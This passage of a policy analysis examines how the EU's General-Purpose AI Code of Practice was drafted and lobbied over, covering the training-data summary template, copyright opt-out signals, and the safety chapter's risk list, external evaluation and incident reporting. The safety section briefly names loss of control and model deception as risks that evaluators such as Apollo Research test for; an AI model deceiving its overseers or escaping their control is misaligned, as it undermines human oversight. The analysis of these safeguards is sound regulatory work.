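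One deletion does not match any request in either lobby paper. The second draft required developers to give the authorities a description of all tests and their results. The final form has no line for them, although Article 53 explicitly includes evaluation results in a model's technical documentation.

### The public summary of training data

The training-data summary is public, unlike the documentation form, and its template also binds companies that have not signed the code. The AI Office based the template's first version on responses to the 2024 consultation, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Jones Day's *European Commission's AI Code of Practice and Training Data Summary Template* (2025) dates that version to 17 January 2025. The AI Office presented it as a preliminary approach to participants in the code's working group on transparency and copyright. Slaughter and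 May's *How to train your GPAI model* (2025) noted that they had until 31 January to comment. The AI Office hoped to finish the template between April and June.

The January version of the training data template had three parts, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers, right holders see approach to EU training data template* (2025): general information on each type of content, a list of sources ranging from datasets to the open internet, and an account of practices such as respecting rights reservations. After comments from 111 stakeholders, the Commission published the final version on 24 July, nine days before the duty took effect. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline".

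The final template keeps the general information and the list of sources and specifies how much detail each needs. Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* lists the main items. Developers must identify large datasets individually but may describe smaller ones together. They must state whether they have commercial licences with rightsholders, which reveals much less than the licence terms would. They must also explain how their crawlers operated and when they collected data. The template requires these collection dates even though the chairs had dropped them from the confidential form and Google had said that providing them was technically infeasible, its only explicit claim of that kind.

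The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the template as requiring developers to list "the top 10% of all domain names", ranked by how much content the developer scraped from each. Small and medium-sized firms can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, which reduces their burden most when the crawl is large. For a crawl of 8,000 domains, a large company lists 800 and a smaller one 400, while for a crawl of two million, the large company lists 200,000 and the smaller one needs only 1,000.

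Before the AI Office produced its draft, Open Future (2024), a think tank that works on digital rights and the commons, proposed listing the top 5% of domains or 100,000 of them. For two million domains, both measures give 100,000, half as many as the final rule requires. But Open Future also wanted a separate list for each dataset, with weights showing how much each domain had contributed. The final rule requires the domain names but not the weights.

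The wording also left developers room to choose. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported in August that it was unclear whether the 10% applied to each type of content or to all of it together, and how developers should measure size. If a developer scrapes 100,000 text sites and 10,000 video sites and takes 10% of each group, it lists 10,000 text sites and 1,000 video sites. If it instead ranks all 110,000 together by file size, the video sites take the first 10,000 places and only 1,000 text sites make the list. Both lists have 11,000 names, but the second omits 9,000 text publishers that the first includes.

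### Did the public lose too much?

Rightsholders wanted more detail in the summary because legislators intended it to help them. Under *Recital 107*, it should enable copyright holders and others with legitimate interests "to exercise and enforce their rights". Initiative Urheberrecht, a German alliance of authors' and artists' organisations, found the final code inadequate for this. Its *Erste Einschätzung des finalen Code of Practice vom 10.7.2025* (2025) objects that developers would give only general origins, such as "web crawling", and types of content, such as text or images.

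This fairly describes the tick boxes in the documentation form, but the template goes further and requires developers to name large datasets and domains. Still, photographers can't learn from the list which of their pictures a developer used, and those whose websites fall outside the top 10% learn nothing from it.

Months earlier, COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, had harshly criticized the third draft of the code. The headline of its *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) continues "copyright transparency is unwanted, and it shows". By that draft, the chairs had already removed the crawler details and the line on copyrighted material from the documentation for authorities.

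Opinion within the industry varied. In Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency*, a contributor to an early proposal for a detailed summary recommended that proposal as a strong starting point, while accepting that it had trade-offs. Hugging Face hosts openly available models and datasets, so it has less to lose from disclosure than a developer that keeps its data private.

Developers can answer that the Act does not require a list of individual works. Recital 107 suggests naming the main data collections and explaining the other sources in narrative form. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes the template in similar terms, as aggregated information that avoids "over-disclosure". The summary also calls for more caution than the documentation form because a company cannot take back what it has published, whereas officials who receive a trade secret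 must protect it under Article 78.

That argument justifies keeping the proportions of a training mix out of the summary, and probably the details of how a developer filters its data. It is much less persuasive for the names of public websites. A site owner can often find a crawler's visits in the server's records, but cannot tell from them whether the developer trained on the pages. A longer domain list would help the owner judge that and would give competitors little they could not guess.

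Despite the protections it got, Google listed exposure of trade secrets among its concerns when it announced on 30 July 2025 that it would sign the code, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Sign EU AI Code, Warns of Competitiveness Risks* (2025).

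## Why did the copyright measures meet such resistance, and how were they rewritten?

The copyright chapter of the GPAI Code affects which works a developer may train on and what it must disclose about them. BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, called it the "make or break" chapter in a paper for a Swedish ministry. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes that paper. It also quotes an insider at a non-profit who had watched the industry resist external testing and called that resistance "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

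### Free to mine unless the owner objects

The 2019 Copyright Directive defines text and data mining as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. Article 4 of the directive lets anyone copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access and the rightsholder has not reserved that use. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers' copyright policies to respect these reservations.

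The directive requires rightsholders to make a reservation "expressly" and in an "appropriate" manner, for instance by machine-readable means if the work is online, but it does not list the valid methods. *A Thousand Times No* (2025), an article in the Journal of the Copyright Society, examines each of these terms and finds that their meanings are all still debated. The chairs therefore had to decide which signals a developer must look for.

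### What a crawler can see

The most widely used signal is robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of a website. Before a crawler downloads any pages, it fetches this file and looks for rules that name it, or for general rules if there are none. The rules list the parts of the site that the crawler may or may not visit, and it skips any pages they forbid. Compliance is voluntary, and a crawler that ignores the rules still gets the pages unless the site blocks it another way.

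A site owner can allow a search engine's crawler and block one that collects training data, but has to know the crawlers' names or else block all of them.

The larger problem is that robots.txt rules apply to web addresses, and whoever runs the website writes them. Suppose a photographer refuses AI crawlers on her own site but licenses a picture to three newspapers, and a reader copies it to a forum. If the newspapers and the forum admit the crawler, it can collect four copies of the picture without breaking any rules. COMMUNIA's *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) makes this criticism for music and film, which mostly reach the public outside the open web. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for the European Parliament, add that robots.txt was not designed for reserving rights, but rightsholders have not agreed on a replacement.

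There are many candidate formats. The TDM Reservation Protocol, or TDMRep, lets a site owner set a yes-or-no flag for text and data mining and link it to licence terms. Other formats put the reservation in the metadata of the image or sound file, so it can travel with each copy. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* describes a "fragmented landscape" in which several of these formats have their own vocabularies.

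*Copyright & AI*, an article on the Disruptive Competition Project, the blog of the technology industry association CCIA, explains why developers do not want to honour every opt-out signal. A site's TDMRep flag may forbid text and data mining while its robots.txt file allows OpenAI's crawler. Platforms routinely strip metadata when they compress files, and two copies of the same photograph can carry different signals. Anyone can alter the metadata, and a camera's digital signature does not prove who owns the copyright.

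Some of these problems are less serious than they sound. A developer can settle conflicting signals by treating any refusal as a refusal, though it will lose some data that the owner meant to allow. Stripped metadata mainly hurts rightsholders, since a developer can still obey the reservations that survive. The article also argues that TDMRep's flag adds nothing to robots.txt; if so, a crawler should be able to read it just as easily. The open-ended list of formats is a more serious problem, because a developer that must honour every "appropriate" format cannot know when it has done enough.

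### Why a developer cannot take a work out again

During training, a model's parameters change slightly with each batch of data, and each change builds on the earlier ones. No single parameter contains a particular novel, so the developer cannot delete the novel as it would delete a file. The only sure way to remove the novel is to take it out of the dataset and train the model again. For the example model with 73 billion parameters, retraining would take another 70,000 chip-days. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, removing one novel would cost about $3.4 million.

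CCIA Europe's *Refocusing the EU copyright framework on its core purposes* (2026) points out that selecting data and training a model often takes 12 months or longer, and calls it "technically impossible" to modify complex datasets midway. This is an overstatement, because a developer can drop a file from data that the model has not yet processed, and from the next dataset. But developers cannot undo training already done, so they have good reason to want reservations settled when they crawl. For the same reason, a reservation that an author makes after the crawl comes too late for the current model.

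### Four measures in three versions

Four of the copyright measures in the second draft from the European Commission changed as follows:

| Measure | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party datasets | "Reasonable and proportionate efforts" to get assurances from suppliers, or to assess samples | "Reasonable efforts" to learn whether the crawlers followed robots.txt | Deleted |
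| Opt-out formats beyond robots.txt | "Best efforts" for machine-readable formats in general | "Best efforts", but only for standardised or generally agreed formats | Firm commitment for standardised or generally agreed formats |
| Infringing outputs | "Best efforts" to prevent overfitting | "Reasonable efforts" against memorisation that repeatedly leads to infringement | "Appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" |
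| Complaints | About unauthorised training on specific works | About breaches of the code's copyright section | About breaches of the copyright chapter, with a duty to act on them |

The third draft narrowed what a developer had to find out about a dataset. It asked only whether the original crawler had followed robots.txt, whereas the second draft had covered the data's copyright status, lawful access and compliance with the limits of the exceptions. Corporate Europe Observatory presents the new wording as a concession that reduced a duty to mere "reasonable efforts", but the second draft already contained that qualification.

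The chairs then deleted the measure. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that, at the last plenary, the chair attributed the deletion to criticism from all categories of stakeholders. Presumably developers found the checks too heavy and rightsholders found them too weak, but the deletion suited developers. It left a large gap, because the remaining measures on data collection cover only web crawling. They do not cover ready-made collections such as LibGen, which contains 7.5 million pirated books and which Meta used to train Llama 3, although copyright law still applies to such collections.

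The measure on opt-out formats became stricter in the last round. The chair had long defended a full commitment to robots.txt alone, arguing that it was the only solution in large-scale use. COMMUNIA and rightsholders wanted the same commitment for any standard that might emerge, and they largely got it. But a format without a standards organisation's backing counts only if rightsholders and AI providers have "generally agreed" on it in EU-level talks. Developers therefore got the closed list they wanted and something close to a veto over additions to it. They also gained a small safeguard, since the third draft bound them to any later version of robots.txt, but the final text covers only versions that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body responsible for the protocol, shows to be technically feasible.

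The chairs had trouble finding the right term for the measure on outputs. Earlier wording referred to overfitting, which is when a model follows its training examples so closely that it may reproduce them. Large providers objected that the word was too vague and that a model needs some overfitting to perform well, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The third draft referred to memorisation instead, but the chair later concluded that this was a technical term without a legal definition. The final text describes the result to avoid, output that reproduces protected training content in an infringing way, and lets the developer choose the safeguards. A company might remove duplicates from its training data, since models memorise repeated passages most easily, or filter the model's output.

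The third draft, which the European Commission published in March 2025, still required signatories to prohibit infringing uses in their terms, with an exemption for open-source models. Corporate Europe Observatory also reports, mistakenly, that this draft replaced the ban with "reasonable efforts". In the final text, open-source providers must at least warn users in the model's documentation.

The narrower complaints procedure matters most to individual authors. Under the second draft, a novelist could have complained that a company had trained on her book without permission. Now she has to identify a breach of the code, such as a crawler that ignored her website's robots.txt. In return, the company must handle her complaint diligently and within a reasonable time, and smaller companies no longer have the exemption the second draft gave them.

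### Who has to prove what?

Google and Microsoft argued in their lobby papers that the checks on datasets and lawful access would "reverse the burden of proof in relation to copyright law". In an ordinary copyright case, the author has to show that someone copied the work. The second draft asked signatories to document what they had done to ensure lawful access and what assurances they had obtained, before anyone had accused them of infringement.

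The argument is weak as a point about court procedure, because the draft did not tell any court to presume infringement if a document was missing, and a company that relies on an exception normally must show that it meets the conditions. The practical complaint is more convincing. Google's *Contribution to the Commission's Call for Evidence on a Targeted Initiative* (2026) explains that developers often cannot find out who owns a work, and that even collecting societies, publishers and authors may disagree about who controls the rights. A developer that examined random samples from a public dataset could end up with thousands of files whose status nobody can establish.

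Rightsholders reply that they already bear the burden of proof, even though they cannot see the evidence. "They never asked, and now we have to prove they used it," Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council told Corporate Europe Observatory. Nina George, the council's honorary president, wanted a list of every title used in training, far more than the public training-data summary provides.

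A case before the EU's Court of Justice shows how much this matters. Like Company, a Hungarian press publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November, advises the judges that the questions about training are inadmissible, partly because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained its models on the publisher's articles. The publisher had more success with its complaint about the chatbot's answers, which anyone can read.

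Both sides are partly right, because they are talking about different facts. A developer often cannot tell who owns a text, but it can usually tell whether a given web address is in its data. Google says it filters billions of addresses out of its crawled training data after valid copyright notices, so searching by address is feasible at this scale. The Atlantic has also built a public search tool for LibGen. It is harder for a developer to prove that it has no copy of a work from another address or in another edition.

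In 2026 the dispute shifted to proposals for a presumption of use, under which a developer would have to show that it had not used a work. CCIA Europe calls this "technically impossible to implement" and warns of excessive litigation. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) prefers the current opt-out, provided that rightsholders reserve their rights through a clear standard. CCIA Europe's warning about litigation is plausible, but its claim of impossibility is too broad, since a presumption is a rule of evidence that a developer with searchable records could often rebut.

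### Does a European opt-out apply in California?

Recital 106 of the Act says that providers must respect EU copyright rules wherever they train. Otherwise a company could train in a country with looser rules, sell the model in Europe and gain an advantage over European competitors. CCIA Europe objects that copyright is strictly territorial, so EU law cannot govern copying on American servers.

The Act could make certain practices a condition of selling a model in the EU without extending copyright itself. But Article 53, the binding provision, requires a policy to comply with "Union law on copyright". If that law does not reach a data centre in California, the policy may have nothing to comply with there, and a recital cannot create a duty of its own. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, examined whether the Act reaches too far. He finds that the recital creates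 more confusion than clarity, according to MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025).

The chairs moved towards the developers on this point. Their second draft repeated the recital's phrase "regardless of the jurisdiction", but the third left it out. The final text asks signatories to check national copyright law before copying anything "in the territory of the relevant Member State". However, the commitment to follow robots.txt has no geographical limit, so it also appears to bind signatories whose crawlers run in the United States.

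Google made a similar argument in the Like Company case. TechnoLlama's *An end to the input/output dichotomy in AI copyright* reports that Google accepted at the hearing that Hungarian law applied, but said that this law could not extend to the place of training. Szpunar discusses training even though he finds the questions hypothetical, and warns that some of his views are provisional. He considers that training involves reproduction of protected works, but he seems to think the mining exception covers it, since he finds "no unreasonable prejudice" to rightsholders in his headings. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study with Google funding, argue instead that training itself is not reproduction, because the model encodes statistical patterns. If the judges agreed, developers would not need the exception for the training step, and a reservation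 would matter only for copies made in the process.

### What each side lost

The final code states that following it does not amount to complying with copyright law, so a signatory can satisfy the AI Office and still lose a copyright case. Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code* concludes that many of the last changes favoured rightsholders. Signatories must now exclude piracy websites from their crawls, where the third draft asked only for "reasonable efforts". This stricter duty is still easier to carry out than the one in the second draft, which covered "widely known" piracy sites and left developers to work out which those were. The final version covers sites that European courts or authorities have identified, with links on an EU website.

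Rightsholders lost the dataset checks and the right to complain about the use of a particular work. They also lost the compulsory public summary of each company's copyright policy, which the third draft turned into a recommendation. The final version requires signatories to publish information about their crawlers and how they handle rights reservations, which the third draft had mentioned only as an example. COMMUNIA's claim that the final version left behind "all public disclosure commitments" is therefore not quite right.

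### The missing list of formats

The final text left the choice of additional opt-out formats to later talks, which have gone badly. The Commission opened a consultation with an original deadline of 9 January 2026 and planned workshops to agree on a list, which it would review at least every two years. CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act* notes that the list is also meant for providers outside the code, which would include xAI, since it did not sign the copyright chapter. CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We* reports strong disagreement in the responses, which covered seven formats.

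The first workshop, in June, also ended in disagreement, and the Commission postponed the second, according to the Disruptive Competition Project blog. The Project complains that the Commission left developers underrepresented by excluding technology trade associations. However, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*, developers that signed the code would themselves be invited by default.

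CCIA wants to leave the matter to the IETF, where a working group is developing a common vocabulary for AI preferences. Google supports that work but says some rightsholders are slowing it down by challenging the principle of machine-readable reservations. There is more agreement about a registry of opt-outs. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) proposes one for the EU, and Google says such registries could be useful if governments oversee their accuracy. A registry could record a reservation for a work instead of a website, though a crawler would still have to recognise the work when it found a copy.

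Politicians have meanwhile begun to consider measures beyond the code. On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament called for new rules to protect creative works from AI training (Euronews, *EU Parliament votes for 'permanent' fix for AI copyright*, 2026). The Commission ran a further consultation on copyright, including its use in AI, from 29 September to 3 November, the day of Szpunar's Opinion.

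## What did developers call unworkable in the safety rules for the most capable models?

The safety and security chapter of the GPAI Code applies only to signatories whose models carry systemic risk. Its chairs assumed this meant 5 to 15 companies. They warned in their statement on the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025) that hundreds of models could cross the compute threshold within a few years unless the Commission acted.

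The chapter's commitments for these companies fell from 19 in the second draft to 16 in the third and 10 in the final text. Developers had asked for simpler rules, but they also objected to particular duties concerning which risks they had to assess, who had to test the model, how often they had to report, and what they had to track after release.

### From a risk to a release decision

A company first writes a Safety and Security Framework describing how it manages risk across its models. It must complete the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

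For each model, the company identifies the risks, develops scenarios in which they could cause harm, and tests what the model can do. It must also define measurable tiers for each risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. The chapter leaves the choice of tiers to each company. In a hypothetical example for cyberattacks, one tier might be a model that finds simple flaws in small programs, and a higher one a model that breaks into a well-defended company network without human help.

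The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors such as tests that miss some of what the model can do. If it isn't, the company has to add safeguards or restrict the release, then assess the model again. The chapter sets no common limit for acceptable risk, so two companies could test similar models and reach different decisions.

Companies must also protect a model's parameters, often called its weights, from theft. They must plan for attackers including a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. A model is exempt if a more capable one is already free to download, presumably because a thief would gain little.

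Finally, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report with its test results and its reasons for going ahead. The report is due when the model goes on the market, but the company does not have to wait for approval. A company acting in good faith can send a short interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later.

### Which risks are compulsory?

The first draft listed six systemic risks, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The list then changed as follows:

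| Version | Risks that every signatory must assess | Status of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; large-scale discrimination | On the list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | As before, with automated AI research now part of loss of human oversight | On the list, if large-scale and illegal |
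| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks; weapons; loss of control; manipulation | Optional |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | Companies must consider it, then decide whether it is systemic |

*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobby paper on the second draft, said the list of risks should contain those that developers can effectively reduce "at the model level". Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google and Microsoft had asked, in identical wording, for checks for discrimination to become optional. The third draft moved "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to a list of other risks for potential consideration. Companies had to check for it only if they could reasonably foresee the risk and it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

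Trade groups then tried to get manipulation off the compulsory list too. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German lobby register that names no author in its text, gives the fullest version of the argument. It says manipulation typically emerges once a company has built a model into a product, and points out that Article 5 of the Act already bans manipulative AI systems. The Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code* makes a similar objection to the broad wording. The chairs kept manipulation on the list but described it more precisely, as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

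### Can a developer measure discrimination without knowing the use?

A developer can measure bias in a model before anyone builds a product on it. For instance, it can write several thousand job applications, change only the applicants' names, and ask the model which candidates it would recommend. Suppose the model recommends about half of them, and the developer wants to detect a gap of two percentage points between two groups. A standard approximation for the number of applications needed in each group is

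n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d² = 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.02² = 10,000

where p is the share of applicants recommended and d is the gap. This gives the developer about an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size at the usual 5% significance level. The 20,000 short requests are a trivial amount of computation for a company that trains models of this kind.

It is much harder to predict how much discrimination the bias will cause, because that depends partly on where the employer sets its cut-off for interviews. Suppose the model's scores follow a bell curve, and it scores one group a tenth of a standard deviation too low. If half of the favoured group passes the cut-off, 46% of the other group will pass, which is 8% fewer. If the employer uses the same model but sets a cut-off that only the top 1% of the favoured group passes, about 0.76% of the other group will pass, or 24% fewer. Whether the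 result is illegal also depends on the job, the employer's reasons and the law that applies.

Developers are right that they cannot measure the final harm in the model alone, but they can measure the tendency that leads to it. The second draft that the European Commission published covered this tendency, since it defined the risk as coming from "model propensities" and excluded intentional misuse. The chairs had also said that a risk could be listed if a developer could assess it but not reduce it, which partly answers the demand to list only risks that developers can reduce.

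The same difficulty affects risks that stayed on the list. A test can show that a model writes working attack code, but the damage depends on who uses the code and against whom. The final chapter therefore requires companies to test models with the kinds of tools users are likely to give them. Companies could test a hiring tool in the same way.

Developers have a stronger argument that discrimination falls outside the Act's definition of systemic risk. The definition covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and much weaker models discriminate too. But it also mentions negative effects on fundamental rights. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) adds that recital 110 of the Act refers to international work that identified harmful bias and discrimination as risks. The digital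 rights organisation called the draft a global outlier.

Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, compared general-purpose models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards instead of certifying every vehicle that contains one. The comparison works well for a bias that thousands of products inherit from one model, but less well for an employer's choice of cut-off, which the model's developer neither makes nor sees.

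### The protest of March 2025

On 25 March 2025, two weeks after the third draft came out, EU lawmakers and the minister who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission to express "great concern". Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers see EU legislators raise ‘great concern’* that they also thought the draft's ranking of systemic risks conflicted with the Act. Corporate Europe Observatory counted eight current and former members of the European Parliament among the signatories, including Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament.

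ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) describes a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. The signatories complained that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary", which they said negotiators had never intended. They warned of models that take extreme political positions, help foreign interference or contribute to discrimination. They wrote that Virkkunen should, if necessary, reject a code that did not protect society from such risks.

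The signatories are well placed to say what the negotiators wanted. But a court would start from the text the negotiators adopted, which includes the restriction to high-impact capabilities. The signatories' complaint is also stronger on fundamental rights than on democracy, because assessing the risk of large-scale manipulation was still compulsory.

Civil-society groups also wrote to the Commission, in a joint letter on the website of the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025). In response to the argument that a shorter list would make compliance easier because many companies already had safety frameworks of this kind, they said those frameworks were not adequate for complying with the Act. In *EU AI Act*, a comment on the third draft, Hugging Face criticised the list because it thought the chairs had defined risks without an established scientific consensus. The company was also disappointed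 that the chairs no longer encouraged larger developers to share their evaluations.

The final text partly accommodated the critics. A company must compile its own list of possible systemic risks from five types of risk, one of which is risks to fundamental rights. The examples of that type include non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and child sexual abuse material. The company must then analyse the listed risks and decide which are systemic.

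That decision still gives developers considerable freedom. The final text lists being specific to high-impact capabilities as an essential characteristic of a systemic risk, so a company can consider discrimination and conclude that it does not qualify. The company then does not have to run the full set of tests, but it must describe in its Model Report how it identified its risks, and the AI Office can question that description. The third draft had made it easier for companies to leave discrimination out.

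### Must an outsider test the model?

Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models but does not say who should run the tests. According to *Key Considerations*, recital 114 lets developers choose between internal and external testing. The Disruptive Competition Project adds that legislators explicitly rejected compulsory external assessment when they negotiated the Act. The chairs thought the recital allowed them to require external assessment in some cases.

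In the second draft, a company needed external evaluation before release if it could not show that the model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess a risk itself. If it searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor, it could rely on its own tests and explain why.

The chairs also recorded the main objections and answered them in unusual detail. Developers had said that assessors were still scarce, that the duty might turn into a system of approval before release, and that it could be unnecessary and onerous. Other participants wanted strict, compulsory testing. The chairs replied that they had limited the duty to certain cases, that the results were due only at release, and that a company was free to disagree with its assessors. Assessors also did not have to be based in the EU, so a European developer could hire an American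 or British team.

*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* still warned that compulsory third-party assessments would create bottlenecks and could expose intellectual property. The third draft kept the requirement, as the British trade association techUK (2025) noted. In response, *Key Considerations* proposed that the code encourage external evaluation rather than require it, and only if the model posed additional risks and the company lacked expertise but could find a qualified assessor. The code would therefore not have encouraged external evaluation for a company with enough expertise of its own, however dangerous its model.

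The chairs did not adopt it. In the final text, independent evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk unless one of two exceptions applies.

One exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on tests of general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from minor differences. The company must also know the reference model well, which in practice means that it built the model or has the parameters and other information needed to assess it. A developer whose new model is clearly its most capable will therefore rarely qualify. A smaller company may not qualify either, even if its model is much weaker than a rival's, because it lacks this information about the rival's model. The second draft had allowed comparison with models on the market in general.

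The other exception applies if the company cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. The shortage alone does not block the model's release, but the company must count the missing evaluation as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is stricter than the second draft, which only required the company to give a justification.

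### Are there enough evaluators?

The final text considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, which allows a rough estimate of how many evaluators the rule requires. Suppose ten companies each release three models a year that need external evaluation for all four compulsory risks. That makes

10 × 3 × 4 = 120 evaluations, or 120 × 20 = 2,400 working days.

A team that works 220 days a year can complete 11 of them, so the companies would need about 11 teams. If 200 models a year needed the same treatment, the companies would need more than 70 teams. The capacity objection therefore depends heavily on whether the Commission keeps the threshold up to date, as the chairs asked.

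Some evaluators already work with the largest companies. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has evaluated models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, examined OpenAI's o1 before its release. Both have published their own findings.

Anthropic and OpenAI evidently found acceptable terms for outside testing, which weakens the objection about intellectual property. The shortage of evaluators looks more real, since both companies turned to METR. The supply also varies by type of risk. METR is best known for testing how well models work on their own, and Apollo Research for testing whether they deceive, so both are well suited to assessing the risk of losing control of a model. Testing for biological weapons risks requires different experts, and some of the necessary information may be secret. Smaller developers will probably find it harder to attract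 any of these teams.

External testing continues after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they can normally delay publication of the findings by at most 30 business days (about six weeks). One of the second draft's indicators had suggested a 60-day notice period.

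Developers had more success with the rules for their own testing teams. *Key Considerations* objected to requiring formal qualifications such as a PhD, and to requiring evaluations in languages that the developer does not claim a model supports. The final text still mentions a PhD, but only as one possible sign of expertise, alongside equivalent experience or three years of relevant work, and it has no language requirement.

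### Performance indicators and six-monthly reports

According to *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, the second draft's key performance indicators set "perverse incentives", and six-monthly reports kept essential staff away from their main work. The paper gave no examples of such indicators, but several in the draft support the first complaint. One was the share of commitments for which a company had written procedures, with a target of 100%, which a company could reach with bad procedures. Another was whether a company's review of its own framework had a positive result, so a company would look worse for finding its own mistakes.

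Not all of the indicators were like this. One was that independent assessors get access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request, which is easy to check and hard to fake. The chairs removed all the indicators in the third draft. The final text requires "adequate" access but sets no deadline, so an evaluator who waits three months would find it harder to show that the developer broke the rule.

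The first draft required a company's report to match the documents it used internally to decide on a release. Respondents warned that legal departments might then insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff could begin it. The chairs therefore dropped the rule and, in the second draft, asked only for the reasoning behind the decision.

The timing of reviews changed more gradually. The second draft required companies to assess the adequacy of their framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, or every six months if that came sooner. The third draft apparently tied this assessment to the particular model. *Key Considerations* objected that most developers would still be training the model four weeks after notification, so they would have to describe risks they could measure much better later. This is a good objection, because a developer has to notify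 the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will cross the threshold. The final text has no such assessment for each model, and companies normally review their framework once a year.

Companies must still update the Model Report for their most capable models every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, they will release a more capable model within a month, or the model is similarly safe or safer. Smaller companies can include less detail.

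The six-month deadline will seldom matter to a company that replaces its best model every few months, because each new model needs a report anyway. The rule for changes between releases is stricter. If a company deliberately alters a model in a way that undermines its earlier safety case, for example by giving the model new tools, the company must repeat the assessment and update the report before releasing the change.

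*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* also called the second draft's public transparency requirements excessive. The final text requires companies to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and lets them remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Office gets the full report, redacted only where national security law requires it.

### Reporting incidents once the weights are public

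Developers were mostly positive about incident reporting in the first draft but asked which incidents counted and how they should find them. The second draft said that companies understood what "undue delay" meant in each case. The final text replaces this with deadlines, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
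| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Companies must report harm even if they only suspect, with reasonable likelihood, that their model caused it. They must send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then a final report within 60 days. They must keep their records for at least five years, up from 12 months in the second draft.

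The change in the last row of the table also strengthens the rules on fundamental rights. Under the second draft, companies were supposed to focus on incidents that were easier to identify, and the draft's examples did not include breaches of fundamental rights. Under the final text, a company that learns its model has led to illegal discrimination must report it within 15 days, even if the company decided before release that discrimination was not a systemic risk.

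*Key Considerations* proposed limiting reporting to confirmed incidents and removing "near misses", in which a model could have caused serious harm but did not, and called their scope unclear. Under the final text, companies do not have to report each near miss separately, but they must include data on near misses that form a pattern probably connected to a serious incident. A near miss can also require a company to reassess its framework or update its Model Report.

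These duties are hardest to carry out for models with public weights. When customers use a model through the developer's service, the developer can search its records of their requests after an attack. But someone who downloads the weights can run the model on a private computer, and the developer receives neither the requests nor the answers. The developer may not know that the person has a copy, because users can pass the files on. A watermark in the output helps little, since whoever runs the model can usually switch off the code that adds it.

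The Disruptive Competition Project complained more generally that developers cannot see how others use their models. This is largely correct for downloaded weights, but some information is public. Developers can look for their models in software repositories, known malware, online forums, research papers, and police or media reports. They can also give users and other companies a way to report problems. The final text lists methods like these and does not require developers of open models to collect records they cannot obtain.

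The reporting deadlines are workable because they begin only when the developer knows that its model was involved. Suppose criminals use a downloaded model to shut down a hospital network, causing serious and irreversible disruption. If the police identify the model three months later and tell the developer, it has two days from that point to make a first report. The developer will rarely know which instructions the criminals typed, but it can record that this information is missing.

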